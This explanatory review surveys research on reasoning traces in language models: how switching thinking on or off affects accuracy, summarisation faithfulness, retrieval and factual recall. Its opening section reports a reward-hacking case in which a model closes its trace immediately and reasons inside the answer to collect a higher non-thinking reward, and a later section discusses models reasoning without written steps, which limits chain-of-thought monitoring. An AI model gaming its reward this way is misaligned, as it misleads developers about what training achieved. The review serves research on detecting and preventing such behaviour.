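To train a model to think only when necessary, developers can give a higher reward for correct answers that have no trace. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can exploit this reward. The training program treats a response as non-thinking if it starts with the marker that closes the trace, so a model can close the trace at once, reason at length in the answer, and still get the higher reward. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

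The reward in question gives 2 points for a correct non-thinking answer and −1 for a wrong one, against 1 and 0 in thinking mode. Suppose that a model is right with probability p wherever it puts its reasoning. Its expected rewards are then:

reasoning in the trace: 1 · p + 0 · (1 − p) = p

reasoning in the answer: 2 · p − 1 · (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The second is larger whenever p is above one half, so on problems the model usually solves, the reward favours moving the reasoning elsewhere rather than giving it up.

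Gan and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with this reward and measured how many of its "non-thinking" answers contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which are typical of traces. The share rose from 3.9 percent after 100 training steps to 17.9 percent after 300 and 94.2 percent after 500. They also tested a model that other researchers had trained with a method called AutoThink. After the first training stage, its two modes differed in little except the position of a marker. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its non-thinking answers averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking responses 11,976.

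One remedy is a length limit that varies with the question. During training, the model answers each question several times, and the limit is twice the average length of the answers that follow a normal trace. A non-thinking response over the limit receives a reward of −2. With this rule, trace-like words appeared in 5.1 percent of non-thinking answers at step 500. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 37.0 percent before training to 41.0 percent, and average length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893.

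Even so, the limit leaves room for a worked solution, since the answer after a trace normally contains one. In one example, the trained model used 579 tokens of its answer to simplify a fraction step by step. It still reasoned in writing, though it no longer explored or doubled back.

### When training removes the trace by accident

Fine-tuning (further training) can also remove a model's trace by accident. Companies often fine-tune a reasoning model on questions and answers from their own field. Most such data contains no traces, so the model learns to answer without one.

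*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* studies this in four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions and tested them every 100 steps on chemistry, maths and code. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty, and separable from the answer. Ordinary fine-tuning quickly made valid traces rarer, a change that measuring accuracy alone could miss. In several settings, the responses that still had a valid trace remained highly accurate, so the models could still reason in a trace but did so less often.

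*Preserving the trace*, a report by the cloud-computing company Crusoe, describes an extreme case. Crusoe fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking to sort customer-support messages by topic, with only the correct labels as training targets. In every run, the share of responses with a valid trace fell from 100 percent to 0.

Crusoe's training answers were bare labels, while those in the chemistry experiment gave an explanation and then a result. A model that learned to imitate the chemistry answers could drop its trace and still write out its reasoning in the answer. We therefore can't tell from a missing trace alone whether a model has stopped writing out its reasoning.

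Twist and colleagues found that a simple change to training preserves many of the traces. They left the missing or empty trace out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model still learned from the answers but wasn't directly encouraged to skip the trace.

### Reasoning that no one writes down

A language model that answers without a written trace can still work through some intermediate steps inside the network. Before it produces a token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer can build on the results of the one below. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps fit in one pass, but writing a step down lets the model use the result on its next pass. That would explain why omitting the trace lowers accuracy only slightly on BoolQ but substantially on GSM8K.

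The prefilled answers give a rough idea of how well a model can do without written reasoning. Qwen3-235B gave a bare answer to 94 percent of the maths problems, and its overall accuracy was 41 percent. Some of the correct answers may have come from memory, because both maths sets have been public since 2021. Lei and colleagues note that other researchers use prefilled answers to look for memorised test questions.

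Models have become better at reasoning without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers looked at models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that recent ones more often solve hard tasks without detailed written steps. The researchers attributed the change partly to architecture, training methods and pressure to save computation.

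Some architectures are designed to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studies models that replace the written steps with a few continuous states, which are lists of numbers that never become words. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. According to *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI uses looping in part of Astra.

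Such a model may do far more computation than Qwen3 to produce the same answer without written steps. A loss measured on an older model may therefore overstate what a newer one would lose.

### What to call the "off" condition

None of these comparisons should strictly be called "no reasoning", because none of them stops the computation inside the network. The outputs can establish at most that the model wrote no reasoning, and only if the responses are bare answers. Qwen3-32B meets that standard on yes/no questions with thinking off, and GPT-5.4 meets it on maths with the strict instruction. The no-trace condition in Ballon and colleagues' trace-cutting experiment also meets it, because the models had no chance to write any working.

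Most other tests show only that the model produced no separate trace, not that it stopped reasoning. This almost certainly applies to Nie and colleagues' non-thinking results on GSM8K, because the other Qwen3 models regularly wrote out their working on the same problems. Those results therefore compare a short worked solution with a long trace followed by a solution.

Discarding the responses that contain reasoning would leave a sample that is too easy, because models tend to give bare answers to the questions that need the fewest steps. A better fix is to choose a task and a method that produce bare answers nearly every time, and to report how often they did.

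Lei and colleagues tested only questions with short answers, where a box separates the result from the working. Long writing, such as a two-page biography, has no such boundary, because a model can set out the main events in the opening paragraph and build on them in the rest. Turning thinking off removes the separate trace, but the model can still work things out as it writes the biography.

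## What happens to writing based on a source document?

When a model writes from a document, reasoning beforehand improves some answers and worsens others. Qwen3-8B wrote worse descriptions of characters in novels with its built-in reasoning trace than with an empty one. In a different test, thinking made the same model's summaries of conversations more complete while barely reducing their faithfulness to the source. The gains are more consistent when a model answers a short question by combining facts from several passages.

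### Describing characters from whole books

The negative result comes from Papoudakis and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-8B books from two collections. BookWorm consists mostly of older novels and plays, and CroSS of novels from 2022 and 2023. Both include human-written descriptions of the characters. The model had to describe a given character in one paragraph, about as long as the average human description (89 words in BookWorm, 295 in CroSS).

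The average book has around 100,000 words or more, far too many for the 32,000 tokens that the model takes in the standard set-up. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore tried several ways of presenting it:

- Coref-32k uses software that works out whom each name and pronoun refers to, and selects the passages that mention the character.
- BM25-32k selects passages with a keyword search for the character's name.
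- Hierarchical-16k splits the book into chunks of 16,000 tokens. The model describes the character from each chunk and then merges the descriptions.
- Incremental-16k goes through the chunks in order, and the model revises one running description after each.
- Lead-128k stretches the context window and gives the model the first 128,000 tokens of the book.

They ran each method with an empty trace and with the built-in trace, and averaged the scores over four random seeds. To test whether a difference was significant, they randomly swapped the two conditions' scores 10,000 times and checked how often this produced a gap at least as large. Each table cell gives the score with an empty trace and then with the built-in one, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

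| Books and method | Agreement with the human description (PRISMA) | Claims that the book supports (entailment) | Answers to questions about the human description |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookWorm, Coref-32k | 19.11 → 18.59* | 52.58 → 49.94* | 13.96 → 13.94 |
| BookWorm, BM25-32k | 17.09 → 17.06 | 58.58 → 58.44 | 13.56 → 13.50 |
| BookWorm, Hierarchical-16k | 19.99 → 19.74 | 70.57 → 71.15 | 15.79 → 15.16* |
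| BookWorm, Incremental-16k | 17.64 → 16.03* | 69.68 → 66.46* | 14.42 → 13.36* |
| BookWorm, Lead-128k | 17.02 → 16.93 | 69.29 → 67.17* | 13.68 → 13.65 |
| CroSS, Coref-32k | 23.13 → 22.26* | 50.01 → 46.84* | 13.03 → 12.52 |
| CroSS, Lead-128k | 22.22 → 18.08* | 66.39 → 66.98 | 13.70 → 10.97* |

Adding ROUGE-L and named-entity overlap brings the total to 35 comparisons. The built-in trace scored significantly lower in 21 of them and significantly higher in none. Seven of the 21 are on ROUGE-L, which fell in every comparison but mostly reflects wording. On the other four metrics, the trace scored significantly lower in 14 of the 28 comparisons. This is good evidence that the trace hurt this model on this task, although with some methods it made hardly any difference.

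Thinking mode made the descriptions less faithful to the source in some setups but not in others. On CroSS with Lead-128k, agreement with the human description fell by more than four points, but the share of claims supported by the book rose slightly. The model apparently made up no more than it did without thinking, but left out more of what the human writer had thought important. With Coref-32k, source faithfulness fell by about three points on both collections.

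CroSS is the cleaner test of writing from a source because the model knows less about the recent novels in it. Given only a title and a character's name, Qwen3-8B scored 11.97 on PRISMA for BookWorm and 7.69 for CroSS. Agreement with the human description fell more on CroSS than on BookWorm with both methods that Papoudakis and colleagues used on both collections. The model's memory of famous books is therefore unlikely to explain the losses.

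Incremental-16k is the only method that got significantly worse on all five metrics when the model wrote a trace. A typical book takes about eight rounds of revision, with a new trace in each. A mistake in an early round can stay in the description and affect later rounds, which may be why this method's loss is larger. But the trace mattered much less than how the book was given to the model. Switching from Coref-32k to Hierarchical-16k raised the share of supported claims by 18 points, while the trace lowered it by at most 3.2 points.

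Papoudakis and colleagues claim in their abstract that reasoning models perform better on character descriptions when their built-in reasoning is off. They tested only one such model, with 8 billion parameters. The only other model they tested both with and without a separate reasoning step, Gemma 3, has no built-in trace, so they had to prompt it to reason. They also had no human ratings. Their conclusion, that the built-in trace "often degrades performance", fits the results better than the abstract does. Neither statement is evidence about summaries, reports or larger models.

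### Summarising conversations

The same model summarised conversations better with thinking on than off. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations, from short chats to meetings and screenplays of up to 32,000 tokens. They ran three of the models both with and without thinking.

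Gemini 3 Pro listed the key facts of each conversation, and human experts decided the doubtful cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 then compared every summary with the list and the conversation. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary contains, conciseness is the share of its sentences that contain a key fact, and source faithfulness is the share of its claims that the conversation supports. The table gives each score first with thinking off, then with thinking on.

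| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Source faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 → 56.8 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 92.9 → 92.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes summaries more complete and concise but raises the risk of hallucination. The first conclusion holds up well in these three models. The second relies on comparisons between different models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (95.7 percent of claims supported) and DeepSeek-V3 (96.2 percent). Within the same model, the drop is 0.3 or 0.4 points. That is small for a test with one summary per conversation and a checker that matched human verdicts about 87 percent of the time, so it is safer to conclude that reasoning has little or no effect on hallucination.

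The trade-off between completeness and faithfulness is clearest in meeting minutes. Turning thinking on raised the share of key facts that Qwen3-14B captured from 35.2 to 43.5 percent, but it also raised the share of unsupported claims from 3.4 to 4.5 percent. The other two models gained 7.6 and 12.7 points in completeness and lost about half a point in faithfulness. Most readers of meeting minutes would probably accept a few more unsupported claims in exchange for a more complete record.

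Longer thinking does not explain the gains. GLM-4.6 used more thinking tokens on simple conversations than on complex ones, but its completeness score rose most on meetings and fell by 4.7 points on everyday chats.

The collection also includes 300 conversations between doctors and patients. Thinking made the summaries of these more complete in all three models, by 3.1 to 5.9 points. Faithfulness rose by 0.3 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.8 in GLM-4.6, and fell by 0.4 in Qwen3-14B. These results don't suggest that thinking makes clinical summaries less faithful. But with or without thinking, between 4 and 6 percent of the claims had no support in the conversation, which is a lot for a medical record. The prompt also only asked for a summary, and the fixed format of a clinical note might change the result. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025)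 found that two models gave less consistent outputs in thinking mode when working with medical images. A single run per conversation can't show that kind of variation.

Nobody has varied the possible factors one at a time, so it is unclear why thinking helped Qwen3-8B on conversations and hurt it on books. On the screenplays, the closest match to the novels, thinking raised its completeness from 29.3 to 31.6 percent and left faithfulness at 89.5 percent. But the average screenplay is about 13,000 tokens long, while the book methods with the largest losses gave the model up to 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, or made it revise repeatedly. The experiments with padded mathematics problems showed that Qwen models can reason less when the input is long. The tasks also differ, since Zhou and colleagues set no length and checked for every key fact, whereas a BookWorm description is short, so the model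 has to guess which few facts a human would choose.

### Reasoning models against reasoning prompts

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a reasoning model wrote the most faithful summaries, but it became less faithful as it reasoned more. The study used 100 documents from each of eight datasets, which included news articles, scientific papers, chapters of novels and tables. GPT-4.1, which writes no built-in reasoning trace, summarised them with a plain prompt and with eight strategies that add reasoning. Some of these tell the model to think step by step, plan, or extract the key sentences first, while others have it revise a draft or pick the best of several. Three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, were given the plain prompt and run at medium reasoning effort.

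Yuan and Zhang measured quality with BERTScore, which rates how close a summary is in meaning to a human-written one. They measured faithfulness to the source with AlignScore, a trained model that rates how well the document supports the summary, and SummaC, which checks sentence by sentence whether the document entails the summary. Across the 12 systems, those whose summaries were closer to the human ones tended to be less faithful (the correlation between BERTScore and AlignScore was −0.685, p = 0.014). Yuan and Zhang describe this as a trade-off between quality and faithfulness.

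This correlation is weaker evidence than its p-value would normally indicate. It places prompts and models on a single scale, although GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in much more than its reasoning. It also depends heavily on some very low scores that seem more likely to come from a scoring error than from a real collapse in faithfulness. On one news dataset, four of the eight strategies have an AlignScore below 12 out of 100, while the plain prompt has 83.5. One of the four chooses the best of several GPT-4.1 drafts, which seems unlikely to make nearly every summary unfaithful. This strategy trails the plain prompt by 12 points on average over all eight datasets, but by only about 3 without the news dataset. Human raters found its summaries slightly more faithful than the plain prompt's, at 4.27 against 4.22 out of 5.

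GPT-5 narrowly came first in source faithfulness. Its AlignScore was 72.86, against 72.18 for GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, and its SummaC score was 34.50, against 34.13. The other two reasoning models scored below plain GPT-4.1 on both metrics. When the prompt included two example summaries, the AlignScore gap grew to more than 12 points, mainly because GPT-4.1 fell to 57.58.

Two PhD students who scored summaries from five of the systems also favoured GPT-5, giving it the highest marks for faithfulness (4.42) and completeness (4.48) but the lowest for conciseness (3.17). G-Eval, which uses a model as the judge, missed nearly all of these differences. It gave every system between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness and put GPT-5 last, while the human scores ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. A study that relied on such a judge could easily miss a trace's effect on faithfulness.

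Yuan and Zhang then varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high on how-to articles, scientific papers and tables. As effort rose, AlignScore fell, SummaC fell more slowly, and similarity to the human summaries hardly changed, a pattern they call over-thinking.

A well-trained model can be the most faithful of the group and still become less faithful when it reasons for longer, so GPT-5's lead over a different model is consistent with its own decline. Only the decline, which comes from comparing GPT-5 with itself at different reasoning settings, is evidence about the effect of reasoning. Even in that comparison, the lowest setting is minimal reasoning, not none.

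Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a cleaner test because its thinking budget can be set to zero. Yuan and Zhang kept the plain prompt and tried three budgets. The scores below are out of 100.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | News, AlignScore | Papers, AlignScore | Papers, SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 87.8 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 97.6 | 47.6 |
| 1,024 | 52.8 | 74.7 | 53.2 |

As measured by AlignScore, a small thinking budget made summaries more faithful, but a larger one erased the gain and, on papers, made them much less faithful. Tables followed the same pattern, though all three scores were close to 99. On papers, however, the largest budget had the best SummaC score. With 100 documents per dataset, one run each and two metrics that disagree, the safest conclusion is that a larger budget doesn't reliably make summaries more faithful. A small budget may well be better than none.

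### Answering questions from retrieved passages

Reasoning is more useful when the model has a specific question to answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best passages into the prompt. Some questions need only one passage, but multi-hop questions require the model to find one fact before it can look for the next. For example, to say where a film's director was born, the model must first find out who directed the film.

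*Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) compares thinking and non-thinking modes on single-hop and multi-hop questions. Thinking generally raised average scores for methods that don't change the model's weights, including plain retrieval. Methods that alternate between searching and reasoning gained most on multi-hop questions. One of them, Search-o1, did slightly worse on single-hop questions but better on every multi-hop set.

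Search-R1, which trains the model to search, was an exception. Its average score was slightly lower in thinking mode for both models tested, with larger drops on several multi-hop sets. Models trained with thinking on ran fewer searches and used many more tokens on reasoning. That is a poor tradeoff for multi-hop questions, because reasoning can't supply a passage the model never looked up. The training differed along with the mode, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace, but it shows a drawback that wouldn't appear in a test with fixed passages.

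A visible reasoning step has a similar effect. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares how ten models answered questions with and without a short reasoning step, keeping the prompt and output format otherwise the same. The models had to cite evidence for their answers. On one-hop questions, the step raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 points; five models improved, two didn't change and three got worse. Several were already close to perfect on these questions, so they had little room to improve. On two-hop questions, all ten models improved, by an average of 12.3 points.

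The built-in trace didn't help with character descriptions, even though they also require a model to combine scattered facts. One difference is that a question specifies what to look for, while a request to describe a character leaves the model to select the facts that matter. Accuracy also differs from source faithfulness, since a model can give the right answer from memory without support in the passages.

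### Which mistakes a trace prevents

Researchers can use simulated worlds to separate kinds of error. For *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that track every fact in a small world, such as a grid of rooms with doors, keys and balls. A model reads a description of the world and answers short questions. An answer that contradicts the program's record counts as a hallucination. Perceptual questions are about things the description states directly. Causal questions are about what would happen next, such as whether a gate stays open after someone takes away the key.

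Besides the grid, there are chess positions and logs of a software agent working in a computer terminal. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers with thinking off, then at medium effort.

| Model | Grid, perceptual | Grid, causal | Chess, causal | Terminal, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 19.7 → 24.0 | 49.0 → 44.0 | 10.4 → 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 20.1 → 25.2 | 50.0 → 48.0 | not tested with thinking off |
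| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 24.5 → 25.3 | 43.0 → 1.0 | 6.6 → 0.9 |

In the grid world, thinking helped the two Claude models read the description correctly but made their predictions worse. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 got 27.1 percent of the causal questions wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model can invent intermediate steps when it makes a prediction, and that a longer trace gives it more chances to do so.

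This is plausible for the grid but doesn't extend to causal questions in general. GPT-5.5's causal errors in the grid barely changed at any effort level, and in chess and the terminal, thinking reduced causal errors in every model that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. On the six hardest of the grid's nine causal levels, Sonnet 4.6's average error rate was 30 percent without thinking and 28 percent with it, so most of the rise seems to come from the three easier levels. In one of those levels, the model must work out which tiles a flood will have reached after a given number of steps.

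Some of the terminal questions can't be answered from the log, and the model should say that it can't tell. GPT-5.5 did so 80.8 percent of the time without reasoning, 76.9 percent at medium effort, 84.3 percent at high effort, and 78.6 percent one level higher. On the other terminal questions, any amount of reasoning made it more accurate. This difference matters for long answers because a writer who doesn't notice a gap in the source is likely to invent something to fill it. Not every model has this problem, since Sonnet 4.6 improved a little on the unanswerable questions with thinking on, from 58.7 to 63.5 percent.

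All of these are short answers in a fixed format. They can show that a reasoning trace helps a model read a log or follow a chess game, but not how often the model would add an unsupported detail to a two-page report.

### Citing sources and checking claims

*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compares low and high reasoning effort on the same 1,000 scientific papers. The average share of references that could be verified rose from 78.3 percent at low effort to 84.8 percent at high effort. Part of the increase may come from a shift towards famous, well-indexed publications, which are easier to verify. The verification rate also doesn't measure whether a reference supports the sentence it follows.

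*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a citation supports the exact point, using court opinions and legal briefs with deliberately altered citations. Models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case but struggled when the case was right and the passage was wrong, often because they accepted a passage on the same topic. In the opinions, GPT-5.4 caught 48.5 percent of these harder errors with no reasoning and 59.8 percent with high reasoning effort. In the briefs, the share rose from 64.0 to 82.0 percent.

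*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a similar improvement in Qwen3 models asked to find and correct false statements in a text. With thinking on, the models located the errors more accurately and corrected them better on one of two test sets. On the other, they caught more errors and said less often that they were uncertain. In their traces, they went through names, dates, places and institutions one by one before giving a verdict.

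The model family that wrote less faithful character descriptions with a reasoning trace became a better checker with one. Checking resembles question answering more than description because each claim specifies what to look for in the source. But thinking didn't expose the impossible statistics in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, and a summary can be faithful to a document that is wrong. In the legal tests, the models that caught more bad citations also flagged more good ones, so someone still has to read the passages.

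## What happens to factual answers written from memory?

Without a source document, a model relies on what it learned in training. On short factual questions, a reasoning trace usually makes the model somewhat more accurate, though it also leads the model to get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The evidence on long answers is weaker. Two reasoning models wrote less accurate long answers than related models that don't reason first, but the trace may not be the cause.

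### Long answers from reasoning models

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared the two reasoning models with related models on six sets of questions that need long answers, such as requests for a biography. They used VeriScore to check the claims against search results, and GPT-4o to pick the more helpful answer in each pair. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | How often GPT-4o preferred it to its relative |
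|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims, so its precision may have fallen partly because it wrote more, since a model that keeps adding facts will reach some that it is less likely to get right. But the averages imply that its unsupported claims roughly doubled. Writing more doesn't explain R1's result, because R1 gave fewer supported claims than V3 and still had lower precision. GPT-4o still preferred the reasoning models' answers, so a test of general helpfulness would have missed the problem.

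Someone choosing between these models for accurate biographies should have picked V3. But the models in each pair differ in training as well as in the trace, so the comparison doesn't isolate the trace's effect. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that the training, which focused on maths and code, caused the difference. All four models are also old now, dating from 2024 and early 2025. Even then, the pattern wasn't universal. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that long reasoning made some models more factually accurate but not others.

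R1 doesn't seem to have lost factual knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked the same two DeepSeek models short questions and took the majority answer from three runs. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, R1 scored 51.3 percent and V3 scored 43.0. On the meanings of medical codes, R1 scored 77.8 percent and V3 scored 54.1. R1 could therefore be better than V3 at retrieving a single fact but worse at writing a long answer that contains many.

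V3 could also recall more than its direct answers suggested. When Zhang and colleagues prompted both models to go through related facts before answering, each scored 56.9 percent on PopQA. On the medical codes, V3's score rose to 71.7 percent and R1's to 79.2 percent.

### Training a model to reason about facts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues then tried to train a model whose reasoning would make long answers more accurate. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model without a built-in trace, and used reinforcement learning with this reward:

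reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

Before this stage, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model on examples of factual reasoning that they had selected for high precision. They also tested an alternative second stage, preference training, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

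| Version of the 8B model | Precision | Supported claims | How often GPT-4o preferred it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no trace | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Trained on examples | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Examples, then preference pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| The same without the relevance term (λ = 0.01, μ = 0) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

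The main result is the rise from 45.0 to 68.1 percent. That model was trained with λ set to zero, which removed the separate detail term. The precision term still slightly favours longer answers because its denominator includes an added 1. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.82, while one with 45 out of 50 scores 0.88. Preference training reached almost the same precision, so the main advantage of reinforcement learning was in detail and relevance. Relevance needs its own term, as the last row shows. That model had the highest precision but the worst answers, because it padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question.

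None of this shows that the trace made the answers more accurate. The reward penalises any response without a trace, and every trained model in the table writes one, so the only model without a trace is the untrained one. A model trained to answer directly, with an otherwise identical reward, might have improved just as much.

The gain also needs confirmation. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it with a tenth of the training. Precision rose only from 35.8 to 36.9 percent on biographies and from 61.9 to 64.7 percent on general factual questions, while the number of supported claims fell. With so little training, this is a weak test of the method. But the reward counts true claims whether or not they are relevant, and the model learned to add irrelevant ones, which appeared in 36 percent of its biographies.

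Another comparison probably understates the gain from the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that has the model state its confidence in each claim. It reports biography scores of 65.9 percent for this method, 47.1 for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, and 45.7 for an untrained model. The 47.1 is identical to the originally published score, so Liu and Wang probably copied it. But the untrained model scored 25.9 in the original tests, which suggests that Liu and Wang's checks are more lenient. If so, both the apparent gain of 1.4 points over the untrained model and the 18.8-point lead of Liu and Wang's method compare scores from two different tests. *Only Say What You Know* proposes another remedy, Calibration-Aware Generation, which also has the model consider its own uncertainty.

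### Short answers with the trace on and off

Short questions allow a much cleaner test, because researchers can switch the reasoning trace on and off in the same model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, did this with five Qwen3 models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly with the trace and without it.

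For the smallest model, 19.32 percent of the questions were right in both modes. Thinking fixed another 12.32 percent and broke 5.38 percent. Accuracy in each mode is therefore:

thinking off: 19.32 + 5.38 = 24.70 percent
thinking on: 19.32 + 12.32 = 31.64 percent

Thinking raised the model's score by 6.94 points overall, but the model no longer got right more than a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking (5.38 out of 24.70).

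| Qwen3 model | Fixed by thinking | Broken by thinking | Accuracy, off → on | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 24.70 → 31.64% | 22% |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 39.79 → 46.11% | 15% |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 52.18 → 56.42% | 14% |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 59.11 → 62.81% | 11% |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 61.19 → 65.14% | 10% |

Thinking raised accuracy at every model size, though by less in larger models. It also made some correct answers wrong. For example, a model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when it wrote no reasoning trace, but when it wrote one, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

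Wang and colleagues call these cases "thinking-induced hallucination", but some of them must be due to chance. A model with an even chance of getting a question right will go from right to wrong in a quarter of all pairs of runs, even when both runs use the same mode. The traces in the broken cases often contain phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", which would be typical of questions the model gets right about half the time. The net gain is more trustworthy than the number of broken answers, because chance flips in the two directions should roughly cancel out.

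### How a trace helps a model remember

Thinking helps even with questions about a single fact, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. One explanation is that the model has stored the fact but can't always retrieve it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B recall facts. They used 1,000 questions from the hard SimpleQA-Verified set and 1,000 from the easier EntityQuestions, most of which involve only one fact. For each question, they drew 100 answers with thinking on and 100 with it off, then estimated the chance that at least one of k answers was right. All three models did better with thinking on, and the advantage often grew as k increased. Thinking therefore produced some correct answers that the models hardly ever gave without it. Questions that needed several steps did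 not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few for a firm conclusion.

Gekhman and colleagues then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a single attempt, accuracy was:

| Trace | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own | 27.9% | 56.9% |

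Most of the single-attempt gain apparently came from having more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. Repeating "Let me think." many times helped more than including it once, so being in thinking mode doesn't explain the effect alone. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, adding filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and the real traces stayed well ahead when the model had many attempts per question. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, random tokens barely improved multiple-choice accuracy, so filler may help more with recall than with problems that need worked steps.

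The content of the trace also matters. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. This short list recovered most of the gain that thinking produced over many attempts. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could when given the list of the first nine from its own trace.

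Remembering this way is risky because the model can also "recall" false facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4 percent of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would explain some of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces for the same question, and those with a false fact still led to a right answer less often on average. This doesn't quite prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since a trace with correct facts may also have gone better by chance in other ways.

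Gekhman and colleagues tested whether these findings could make a model more accurate by simulating selection among its reasoning traces. Keeping only traces that recalled facts, all of them correct, raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. More than half of each gain came from dropping traces that recalled no facts.

### What the strongest models store and recall

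In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they turned thinking off, gave it the original text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer each of four separate questions about it correctly in more than half of its attempts. Two of the four questions asked about the fact in reverse. For example, if one question asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, a reversed one could ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

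Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them without thinking and 11 to 12 percent with thinking. In models with built-in reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't retrieve directly. It recovered at most 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored, and some of those may have been good guesses.

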